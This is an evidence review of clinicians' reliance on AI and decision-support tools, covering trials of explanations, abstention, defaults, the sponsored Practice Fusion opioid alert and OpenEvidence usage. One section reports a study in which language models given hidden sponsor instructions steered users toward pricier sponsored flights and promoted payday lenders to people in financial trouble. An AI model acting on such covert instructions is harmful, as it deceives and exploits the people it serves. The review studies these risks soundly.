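Older experiments on diagnostic suggestions show that the contents of a list can change which diagnoses clinicians consider. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), participants listed possible diagnoses. Their lists included the correct one 69% of the time when they only had a prompt to think of alternatives, 89% when they also saw a checklist that contained the correct diagnosis, and 66% when the checklist left it out. The incomplete checklist therefore did little harm compared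 with the prompt alone, but it didn't help.

A list of suggested diagnoses that includes the one a doctor already favours may discourage her from looking further. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022) reports an experiment in which the suggestions either included or left out the most likely diagnosis. Physicians changed their initial diagnosis more often when the list left it out. Neither group differed significantly from physicians who got no list, so the effect may be small. The physicians' initial certainty had the clearest influence, as those who were more certain asked for less information and changed their minds less. If Ruth Hale's doctor is already confident of pneumonia, a list that includes it could make the doctor even less likely to look further.

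Fewer experiments have tested whether the order of correct and incorrect advice matters. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012) compared participants who got a run of correct suggestions and then a run of incorrect ones with participants who got the reverse. The earlier suggestions did not affect how readily they accepted the later ones. This is mildly reassuring, because a run of good advice might make people careless, but with 38 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

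None of these three experiments moved the same option up and down a list, which is the test needed for Ruth Hale's two blood thinners. A hospital could easily do this by having its software put each drug first for a random half of suitable patients, then counting how often doctors chose the first drug listed. If position made no difference, they would choose it 50% of the time. About 194 prescriptions would be enough to detect a rise to 60%, by the same sample-size formula as for the biased drug recommendations.

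## Experiments on ways to improve checking

Most attempts to improve how clinicians check AI recommendations change what the tool displays or when it displays it, and a few train the clinicians. The aim is appropriate reliance, but some of the experiments measured only average accuracy.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation gives a doctor something to check, such as a false statement that Ruth Hale has had no recent operations.

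Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for AI advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others got GPT-4's advice, including its errors, as a single answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

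Compared with no AI, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single answer added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, counting only the first diagnosis for the list. The ranges cover cases with sound and faulty explanations.

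| Format | Model correct | Radiologists followed correct advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was right. It helped compared with the list, but radiologists who got a single answer rejected wrong advice about as often as those who got the reasoning. Some of the gain may come from better advice, since the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning and in 15 when it gave a single answer. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning. Another, limited to cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant benefit.

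The ranked list did badly even though doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so radiologists stop considering anything else. But the list's first answer was wrong in seven cases, while the step-by-step answer was wrong in only four, so the list's errors may also have been more tempting.

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues gave 111 medical students 25 exam questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. Solan reports in *Study* (2026) that the students got 21% right with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised their average confidence from 1.4 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale.

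These students had not started their main clinical rotations, and 21% is about what they would have scored by guessing among five options. They could hardly have checked an explanation against their own knowledge. But it is odd that correct explanations didn't help. When an explanation was misleading, students chose the wrong answer it supported about 64% of the time (70% of the 91% they got wrong). If they had followed correct explanations as often, they would have scored far more than 23%. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to an answer, in which case the trial overstates how much more explanations harm than help.

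Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a more balanced effect in 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations raise overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 44% of the time, and in the experiment it was right 73% of the time. But the purpose of a doctor's check is to catch the AI's errors, and explanations made the students worse at this.

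Physicians may be harder to mislead than lay people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which lay people's diagnostic accuracy fell by about 21% when a language model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But heatmaps did not protect hospital clinicians from the biased models that overdiagnosed one disease.

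Citations let a doctor compare an answer with its source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No group saw the model's answers without sources, so the improvement may not be due to the citations.

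When doctors had been right and the model was wrong, those who found no support for the model's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the model's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and doctors who already lean towards the model's answer may read its sources more generously. Relying on the sources was sensible in general, because the model was right on 93% of questions where most raters found support and on 66% of the rest. The result is still a difficulty for the FDA's fourth criterion, because a doctor who reviews the sources can become more convinced of a wrong answer.

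### Who goes first

Having doctors commit to an answer first brought no overall gain in the heart-sound trial, though it should help if anchoring is the problem. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a custom version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first using conventional resources, then saw the AI's. For both groups, the system then showed the two analyses side by side, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and added a short critique of each diagnosis.

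Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the doctor-first group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). It also averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the doctor-first group, though this difference could be chance.

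This doesn't show that AI-first is safer, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored 87%. With advice that good, whichever order makes doctors follow it more will look better. The side-by-side display seems promising, because doctors with ordinary GPT-4 had gained only 2 points in an earlier trial with the same cases, but the two trials involved different doctors.

The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. When the doctor went first, the model's input included the doctor's answer, so the model's agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. A developer could avoid this by having the model analyze the case before giving it the doctor's answer.

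Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may also resist good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, participants kept 85.6% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time. They corrected 139 mistakes and gave up 82 right answers, a net gain of 57 in nearly 2,000 cases.

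### Letting doctors set the weights

A doctor may not know why a drug comes first on a ranked list. Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, tested sliders that let doctors set how much each outcome counts in a ranking of antidepressants. The software calculated each drug's score as a weighted average, where *v* is a predicted outcome and *w* its weight:

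*score* = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Emma, one of the study's invented patients, worries about weight gain and sexual side effects. Sertraline ranks first of five drugs on her predicted chance of remission alone, at 46%, and bupropion ranks last, at 39%. If her chances of avoiding each of the two side effects count as much as remission, a simplified calculation puts bupropion first, with (39 + 98.8 + 95) / 3 = 77.6, and sertraline fourth, with 72. Changing the weights changes the top-ranked drug, although the predictions stay the same.

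In the pilot, 22 psychiatrists and family doctors chose a drug for each of three patients, then used a different display for each patient. One display showed only the predictions, another ranked the drugs using weights set by three senior psychiatrists, and the third let the doctor set the weights. Doctors changed their choice in 33.3% of cases with their own weights, 26.3% with the predictions alone and 15.8% with the experts' weights. Given the number of initial choices on record, those percentages correspond to about six, five and three doctors, so they are weak evidence about which display leads more doctors to change their choice.

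The doctors rated their own weights more useful (4.2 out of 5) than the predictions (3.3) or the experts' weights (3.4). But the predictions were simulated, and the researchers didn't measure whether the changes improved treatment.

Sliders could expose some biased rankings by letting a doctor see whether a drug's rank follows from the weights she chose. They can't correct a biased prediction, and they wouldn't help with Ruth Hale's two blood thinners, which would tie under any weights.

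### Asking for a neutral comparison

In the crisis-line experiment, neutral flags made clinicians less likely to follow a biased model. Doctors can also try wording their own questions neutrally, which might reduce the bias in the answer.

The evidence for asking for a neutral comparison first comes from outside medicine. In *Just Ask for a Table*, 12 models received hidden instructions naming the airlines that sponsored a booking site. They then helped a user choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one at $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models.

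The table may have mattered little, because the same request also included a rule to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. Using that rule without a table cut the open models' rate to 2.4%. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser cut it only to 20.1%.

The result may not carry over to drugs. The models in the flight test were given both options and their prices, whereas a model that recommends a drug often has to come up with the options itself. In the Nature Health study of drug products, models told to prefer cheaper products still concentrated their choices on a few. Hale's doctor could come closer to the conditions of the flight test by naming both blood thinners and asking for a table of their bleeding risks, interactions and prices.

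Harmful products were an exception. The two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders to people in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers didn't try the table request in these cases. They argue it wouldn't help, because someone in that position can't shop around.

### Displayed uncertainty

Showing doctors how uncertain each output is could direct their attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong, but the evidence that this works is thin. In a small study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. The score alone did not prevent overconfidence in the predictions. Explaining the uncertainty lowered experts' confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty, but had mixed effects when wrong predictions had low uncertainty,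 which is when doctors most need a warning.

In another study, *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors reviewed areas that an AI tool had marked on spinal scans. Displaying the tool's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither figure measures how many errors they caught, and they may have been faster because they checked less.

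*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that clinicians often struggle to interpret uncertainty and may ignore it, and attributes part of the problem to scores that combine two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a tool gives Ruth Hale, who recently had a knee operation, a 60% chance of pneumonia. Her doctor can't tell from that number alone which kind of uncertainty it reflects. If patients with her symptoms really do vary that much in whether they have pneumonia, another test would help. If the model learned from too few patients with recent knee operations, the doctor should put less weight on the number.

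### Tools that abstain

A tool can also withhold an output that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), from the same Michigan group as the biased-model experiment, tested this with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician received three cases without AI and six with it. For about half of them, the tool showed all its scores for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. For the rest, it replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you".

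| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw those scores. They may have taken a missing score to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases.

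Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 percentage points more of the needed treatments with AI than without it. For clinicians who had never used such tools, the difference was 13 points. Practice may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The experiment gave abstention an unusual advantage because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, whereas a real tool has to predict which scores are likely to be wrong. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* (Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested such predictions on heart ultrasounds, without clinicians. The models estimated ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. One model's average error was 6.1 percentage points when it answered every case, 5.2 when it answered only the half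 with the lowest predicted risk of error, and 3.9 when it answered only the lowest-risk fifth. A hospital would have to send half of the scans back to its staff for a modest gain. A newer model with a wider range of tasks benefited less from abstaining.

Abstention could also affect some patients more than others. The models made larger errors on scans with contrast dye, which were more common in patients with obesity, and on poor-quality views, which were more common in older patients. If a tool abstains more often for these patients, clinicians may also miss their treatment more often.

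### Warnings, training and planted errors

A warning about the tool's errors is the simplest thing to add. Vicente and Matute had 175 university students play clinicians who used an AI tool to classify tissue samples. They told one group that the tool was 20% wrong, another that it was 80% correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy. Students told "20% wrong" picked up less of the tool's bias, although "80% correct" contains the same information. The participants were 18 years old on average, so the result needs repeating with clinicians.

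General exercises in trust seem less useful. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* found that asking doctors to consider how far to trust an AI's list of diagnoses did not improve their accuracy. The doctors overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and the exercise did not include feedback on this error. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, doctors who had received 20 hours of AI training were still misled by wrong advice.

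Training with planted errors would supply the missing feedback. A doctor would work through simulated cases, some with deliberately wrong AI advice, and then learn which errors she had missed. The physicians who learned false lessons from the invented drug showed that ordinary practice often doesn't teach this. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends such simulations, along with a pause whenever the AI's advice conflicts with bedside findings, but does not test either proposal.

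The closest evidence on practice with AI tools is weak. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey of 372 senior medical students who used AI tools under supervision for a year. Heavier use was followed by higher self-rated AI literacy, which was associated with higher self-rated critical thinking. But nobody tested whether the students caught more errors.

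A trial of planted-error training would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train half the doctors in a group, then give all of them new cases with a mix of right and wrong advice. Each half would need to see about 97 wrong recommendations in total, or about five for each of 20 doctors, to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong advice that doctors reject. A real trial would need more, because one doctor's answers tend to be similar. It would also have to measure how much right advice the doctors rejected.

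### Strength of evidence and cost in time

The table lists the remedies roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Effect on wrong advice | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Randomised, 259 clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | Fewer unneeded treatments, but no fewer missed ones | A full unaided decision whenever the tool abstains |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Randomised, 101 radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | Better than a ranked list, similar to a single answer | About 125 more words to read than a single answer |
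| Doctor first, then both views side by side | Randomised, 70 doctors (Everett and colleagues) | Not measured | About a minute more per case than AI first |
| Citations | Before and after, 46 doctors (Chanda and colleagues) | Less resistance when a source seemed to support the error | Reading the sources |
| Warning about errors | Randomised, 175 students (Vicente and Matute) | Less bias picked up from the tool | Seconds |
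| Displayed uncertainty | Small studies | Little from a score alone | Six or seven seconds saved per scan in one study |
| Doctor's own weights | Pilot, 22 doctors (Kleinerman and colleagues) | Not measured | About six minutes per case, similar to the other displays |
| Neutral comparison | Twelve models, no clinicians (*Just Ask for a Table*) | Almost no sponsored flights | One sentence to type |
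| Training with planted errors | Proposal | Unknown | Training time away from patients |

The remedies with the strongest trials are not clearly the best ones to adopt. Clinicians miss treatments when the AI abstains, and radiologists were no better at rejecting errors when shown step-by-step reasoning than when shown a single answer. Warnings and neutral questions have weaker evidence but need almost no resources, so a hospital could reasonably try them now and track the results. An extra minute per case is harder to justify without proof that it catches errors. It may be worthwhile for a difficult diagnosis, but a doctor who added it for 30 routine patients would lose half an hour a day.

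## What records from tools in use show

Records from ordinary care avoid two weaknesses of experiments, in which participants know that researchers are watching them and usually no real patient is at risk. One prosecution produced a detailed account of what happened when a drug company paid for the advice on doctors' screens.

### How an opioid maker bought an alert

Practice Fusion gave independent doctors a free electronic record system and earned money from advertisements and sponsored alerts. Roughly 30,000 practices came to use it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil cases. It admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to build an alert that would increase the maker's sales.

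The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) sets out these admissions without naming the opioid maker. The department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* identifies it as Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, which pleaded guilty over the payments in November 2020.

Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013. One early idea was an alert to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped it. By March 2015, Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids. Immediate-release opioids were less dangerous but earned Purdue less, so the alert would target patients already taking them, as well as patients who had never taken an opioid.

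Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in sales. They kept this estimate out of the written proposal and planned to explain it in person. They also included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

Purdue's marketing staff then helped design the alert, and at their request it listed extended-release opioids as a treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, a clinician with no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved that change before any practising doctor saw the alert.

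The contract took effect on 1 March 2016 and promised that the project would follow national guidelines. Two weeks later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe an opioid, to start with an immediate-release one. People at both companies who were developing the alert read this guideline and left its recommendations out.

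### What doctors saw and what they prescribed

The alert went live in July 2016 and had three parts. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more. The third was an instruction to make a treatment plan, with a menu of nine options. "Opioid therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" was sixth on the menu, below physical therapy and non-opioid painkillers.

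This menu was biased because it offered extended-release opioids as an equal option to patients who should not have had them, and because it drew doctors' attention to pain so often. A doctor who checked the menu for bias would have found very little, since the options were in alphabetical order, no brand name appeared, and all the treatments were real. If Ruth Hale had reported moderate knee pain at two visits after her operation, her doctor could have seen the same menu as for a patient with years of severe pain.

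By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits. The next month, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing was generally shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The same presentation showed that pain had eased in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share of any treatment compared. Those patients may have had worse pain to begin with, so the figure doesn't prove the drugs worked less well, but it didn't support promoting them either. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it continued until spring 2019, by which time the alert had fired about 230 million times.

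According to the US Department of Justice, health professionals who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the alerts increased prescribing, because they appeared for patients in pain, whose doctors already had more reason to prescribe painkillers.

Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, made a better comparison using Medicare records. They compared changes in prescribing between 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's system before the alert existed and about 52,000 doctors of the same specialties in the same areas who used other systems. While the alert was active, Practice Fusion's doctors had 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids than expected from the other doctors' trend, or about 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year. Claims for short-acting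 opioids did not rise.

Opioid prescribing was falling nationally, and the alert slowed that decline among doctors using Practice Fusion. Their average long-acting opioid claims fell from 16.2 a year in 2013–2015 to 13.7 in 2016–2018, while the other doctors' average fell from 17.5 to 13.9.

A doctor could not notice one extra prescription a year in her own work, and she might have had a plausible reason for writing it. Across the 5,401 doctors, however, 0.8 extra claims each adds up to about 4,300 a year, counting only Medicare patients.

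From 2019 to 2021, after the alert had ended, Practice Fusion's doctors still had 11.6% more claims for long-acting opioids than predicted. Prescribing had fallen a lot by then, so this was only about one extra claim per doctor per year. The gap was similar among doctors who had moved or changed employers and so had new patients, so continued requests from patients who had become addicted probably don't explain it. This persistence fits the experiment in which students kept making a biased tool's errors after they no longer had the tool. State limits on opioid prescribing did not shrink the gap, but it was smaller in states where the settlement attracted more public attention.

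Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the independent practices that used free software may have been slower to follow the CDC guideline, which came out in the same year as the alert. The two groups had similar trends before the alert, and their short-acting prescribing did not diverge afterwards, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

### How the scheme came to light

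VTDigger reports that the alert stopped only when prosecutors told Practice Fusion that criminal charges were coming. Doctors could reject the opioid option for any patient, and many surely did, but that didn't stop the alert from appearing to other doctors.

Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, traces the discovery to a lawsuit unrelated to opioids. Annette Monachelli died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013, and her husband sued her doctor for failing to order a scan. The electronic record showed that the doctor had ordered one, but nobody had performed it. Owen Foster, the government lawyer who defended the clinic, began to investigate its electronic records software. What his office learned led it to investigate other makers of such software, including Practice Fusion.

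Some users may never have noticed the alert. Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist who had used the system for five years, told the Los Angeles Times that she didn't recall seeing it. In DocNotes' *When sponsored CDS is a crime* (2020), a doctor who had worked at Practice Fusion describes an earlier proposal for a statin maker to sponsor an alert about patients who might benefit from a statin. The alert was based on clinical evidence and recommended no particular brand, but he wondered how clinicians would know that a drug company had paid for it.

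Clinicians could not have known from the alert's content that it was sponsored. To address this, the settlement required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion used it. The settlement also resolved allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, but no court decided whether the company was liable for those.

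### Defaults and ordering lists

Hospitals that rearranged their own ordering screens have changed prescribing much more than Practice Fusion did. Their aims were usually good, but the same technique could steer doctors towards a sponsor's drug.

The best evidence is *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021), a randomised trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx. The researchers set the default for new opioid prescriptions to 10 tablets at half the sites. The default had typically been 30 tablets or blank, and doctors could still enter any number. Over 18 months, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%.

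After adjustment, the default accounted for 7.6 points of that 15.8-point rise, or about half. The share also rose at the sites with unchanged software, from 28.4% to 36.0%, so a hospital without a comparison group might have credited the default with the whole rise. The default's effect was 2 points larger after the first six months.

The average prescription shrank by only about two tablets, and the total opioid dose over 30 days did not fall significantly. In an exploratory analysis, repeat prescriptions rose by 4.8 percentage points more for the most tightly controlled opioids than for the others. Some of the patients who received repeat prescriptions may have needed more than 10 tablets. A default chosen to protect patients can be wrong for some of them, so doctors still have to notice which patients need a different amount.

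Other hospitals report larger effects from weaker designs. In July 2023, Stanford revised the list of antibiotics that its primary care doctors could order from, highlighting the recommended drugs and preselecting a five-day course. It did not teach the doctors about the change or tell them about it. *Simply Scripting Success* (Smith, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that, among orders placed from the list, the recommended choice rose from 8% to 44% for pneumonia and from 47% to 58% for skin infections. Orders that doctors placed without the list did not improve.

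The improvement among orders placed from the list may overstate the effect of revising it. Doctors placed 82% of antibiotic orders from the list before the revision and 64% afterwards. If doctors who wanted a different drug stopped using the list, the remaining list orders would look better even if no doctor had changed her choice of drug. The improvement for pneumonia is probably too large for this to explain fully, but it is based on only 86 visits, before and after combined.

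Removing an option can have an even larger effect. The Bristol Royal Infirmary in England took starch, an intravenous fluid, off a prescribing template in 2009, though doctors could still order it elsewhere in the system. Average use fell 96%, from 480 ml to 21 ml per patient (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013, *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*). The clinicians already intended to use less starch, so part of the fall might have happened anyway.

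| Change to the screen | Before | After | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 10 opioid tablets (Bachhuber and colleagues) | 38.3% of prescriptions for 10 or fewer | 54.1% | Randomised; effect 7.6 points |
| Recommended pneumonia antibiotics highlighted (Smith and colleagues) | 8% of list orders followed guidance | 44% | Orders placed without the list, which did not improve |
| Starch removed from a template (Herbert and colleagues) | 480 ml per patient | 21 ml per patient | None |

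None of these changes isolates the effect of an option's place in a list. *The Effect of Regimen Frequency Simplification on Provider Order Generation* describes a Korean hospital that reordered its list of dosing schedules to put the most frequently prescribed first. But the hospital also advertised the changes on posters and at meetings, so its records don't show the effect of the new order alone. Sorting by popularity is convenient, but if doctors tend to choose the option at the top, it will also entrench their past choices.

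Preselecting one of Ruth Hale's two blood thinners could well have a larger effect than the 7.6 points in the Bronx, because her doctor has no medical reason to change the drug. A doctor who sees 10 tablets preselected for a patient who needs 20 does have a medical reason to change the number.

### Alerts that clinicians reject

Hospital software usually logs whether clinicians accept or override an alert. *Price transparency at the point of prescribing with real-time prescription benefits* analysed about 88,000 alerts that offered prescribers a drug that would cost the patient less. Prescribers switched to the cheaper drug in 32.4% of cases and otherwise kept their original order.

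Prescribers' odds of accepting an alert were about ten times as high when the patient's insurance did not cover the original drug at all, and much lower when the alternative needed the insurer's prior approval, which means paperwork. Prescribers were also more likely to switch drugs if the patient was Black or had public insurance. That might reflect attention to what patients could afford, or an assumption about it. A hospital can look for such patterns in its own log.

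An override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians were right to override. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues reviewed more than 150,000 alerts about outpatient prescriptions in Massachusetts. Clinicians had overridden just over half, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. A hospital that pressed its doctors to accept every alert would have prevented the inappropriate overrides, but also the appropriate ones.

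### The Epic sepsis model

The override rate is especially hard to interpret for sepsis alerts. In a 2021 evaluation by University of Michigan researchers, the first version of Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases but generated alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, only 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Doctors therefore had many alerts to check and learned little from them that they didn't already know.

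Michigan researchers later found that the first version did much worse when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. A score that rises after a doctor orders tests for infection partly reflects that doctor's own suspicion, so it is a poor second opinion.

The second version does better, but most of the patients it flagged in the 2026 test at four health systems did not have sepsis, so a doctor who dismissed most of these alerts would usually be right.

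At the thresholds used in that test, 40% of patients with sepsis would trigger no alert. Their doctors would have nothing to override, so an omission error would not appear in the override log. To find those errors, a hospital has to start with the patients who turned out to have sepsis and check which ones the model missed.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Clinicians may also become worse at the task the tool helps with, which would make them worse at checking it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

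Li and Zhou cite this study as evidence that relying on a tool can change professional habits. Doctors who get used to a tool pointing out growths may search less carefully without it. The six-point fall is large enough to matter because a missed adenoma may not be found until it has become cancer.

However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the centres' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The results with AI support this objection, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Unless the AI itself made detection worse, another factor, such as workload or a different mix of patients, probably lowered the rate.

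Loss of skill is still plausible, and the Practice Fusion records suggest that software can have a lasting effect on doctors' habits. But the colonoscopy result needs to be repeated with a comparison group whose workload rises without AI.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI language model. It reads the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupts only if it detects a potentially serious problem. In 2025, Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

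With AI Consult, the clinician makes the decision and the software then checks it, which reverses the usual order. If Ruth Hale's doctor had written "pneumonia" in the notes along with the swollen leg and the recent operation, a tool like this could have flagged a possible blood clot. The doctor would already have formed her own view, so a wrong warning could do harm only by changing her mind. The heart-sound experiment showed that this can happen.

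At first, Penda's clinicians left many of the tool's most serious warnings unresolved, so installing it was not enough to make it work well. Penda also coached clinicians to act on the warnings.

The result is weaker because OpenAI staff co-wrote the study and the reviewers judged the visits from written records. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could reduce apparent errors more than it improves care. The share of patients who later said they felt no better did not differ significantly between the groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so the tool may still have helped those with serious illnesses, but the study can't show that it did.

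### A tool in use before anyone has measured its effects

Language models have spread through US medicine much faster than evidence of this kind. The largest record of their use is a study of OpenEvidence that JAMA published in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Jeannot (2026), *OpenEvidence*, a commentary on the study, reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next.

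A third of physicians' questions concerned treatment, and about one in seven concerned diagnosis. Jeannot notes that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions, so treatment, the most common use, is among the least tested. A tool that does well on exams may still do poorly on harder questions of the same kind. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) mentions an unpublished study in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45% of difficult medical questions correctly, despite a perfect score on the US licensing exam.

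Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, where mistakes are harder to spot. Nonalgorithmic puts the share of such questions at 35% to 88%, depending on the specialty. The highest share, in emergency medicine, probably overstates the problem, because emergency doctors treat heart attacks and broken bones every week, yet a question about either could count as belonging to another specialty. Harvard Medical School reports that the researchers used a language model to sort the questions, so the share also depends on how the model classified them.

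Physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence the most relative to their numbers, followed by doctors still in training. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong advice. If the same is true of written answers, the doctors who use OpenEvidence most may be the least able to check its answers, though they may also gain the most from good ones.

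Three of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the service. These interests are less of a concern for a count of questions than for a claim about accuracy. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, whether clinicians followed them or how patients fared. The accompanying editorial warns that a citation does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

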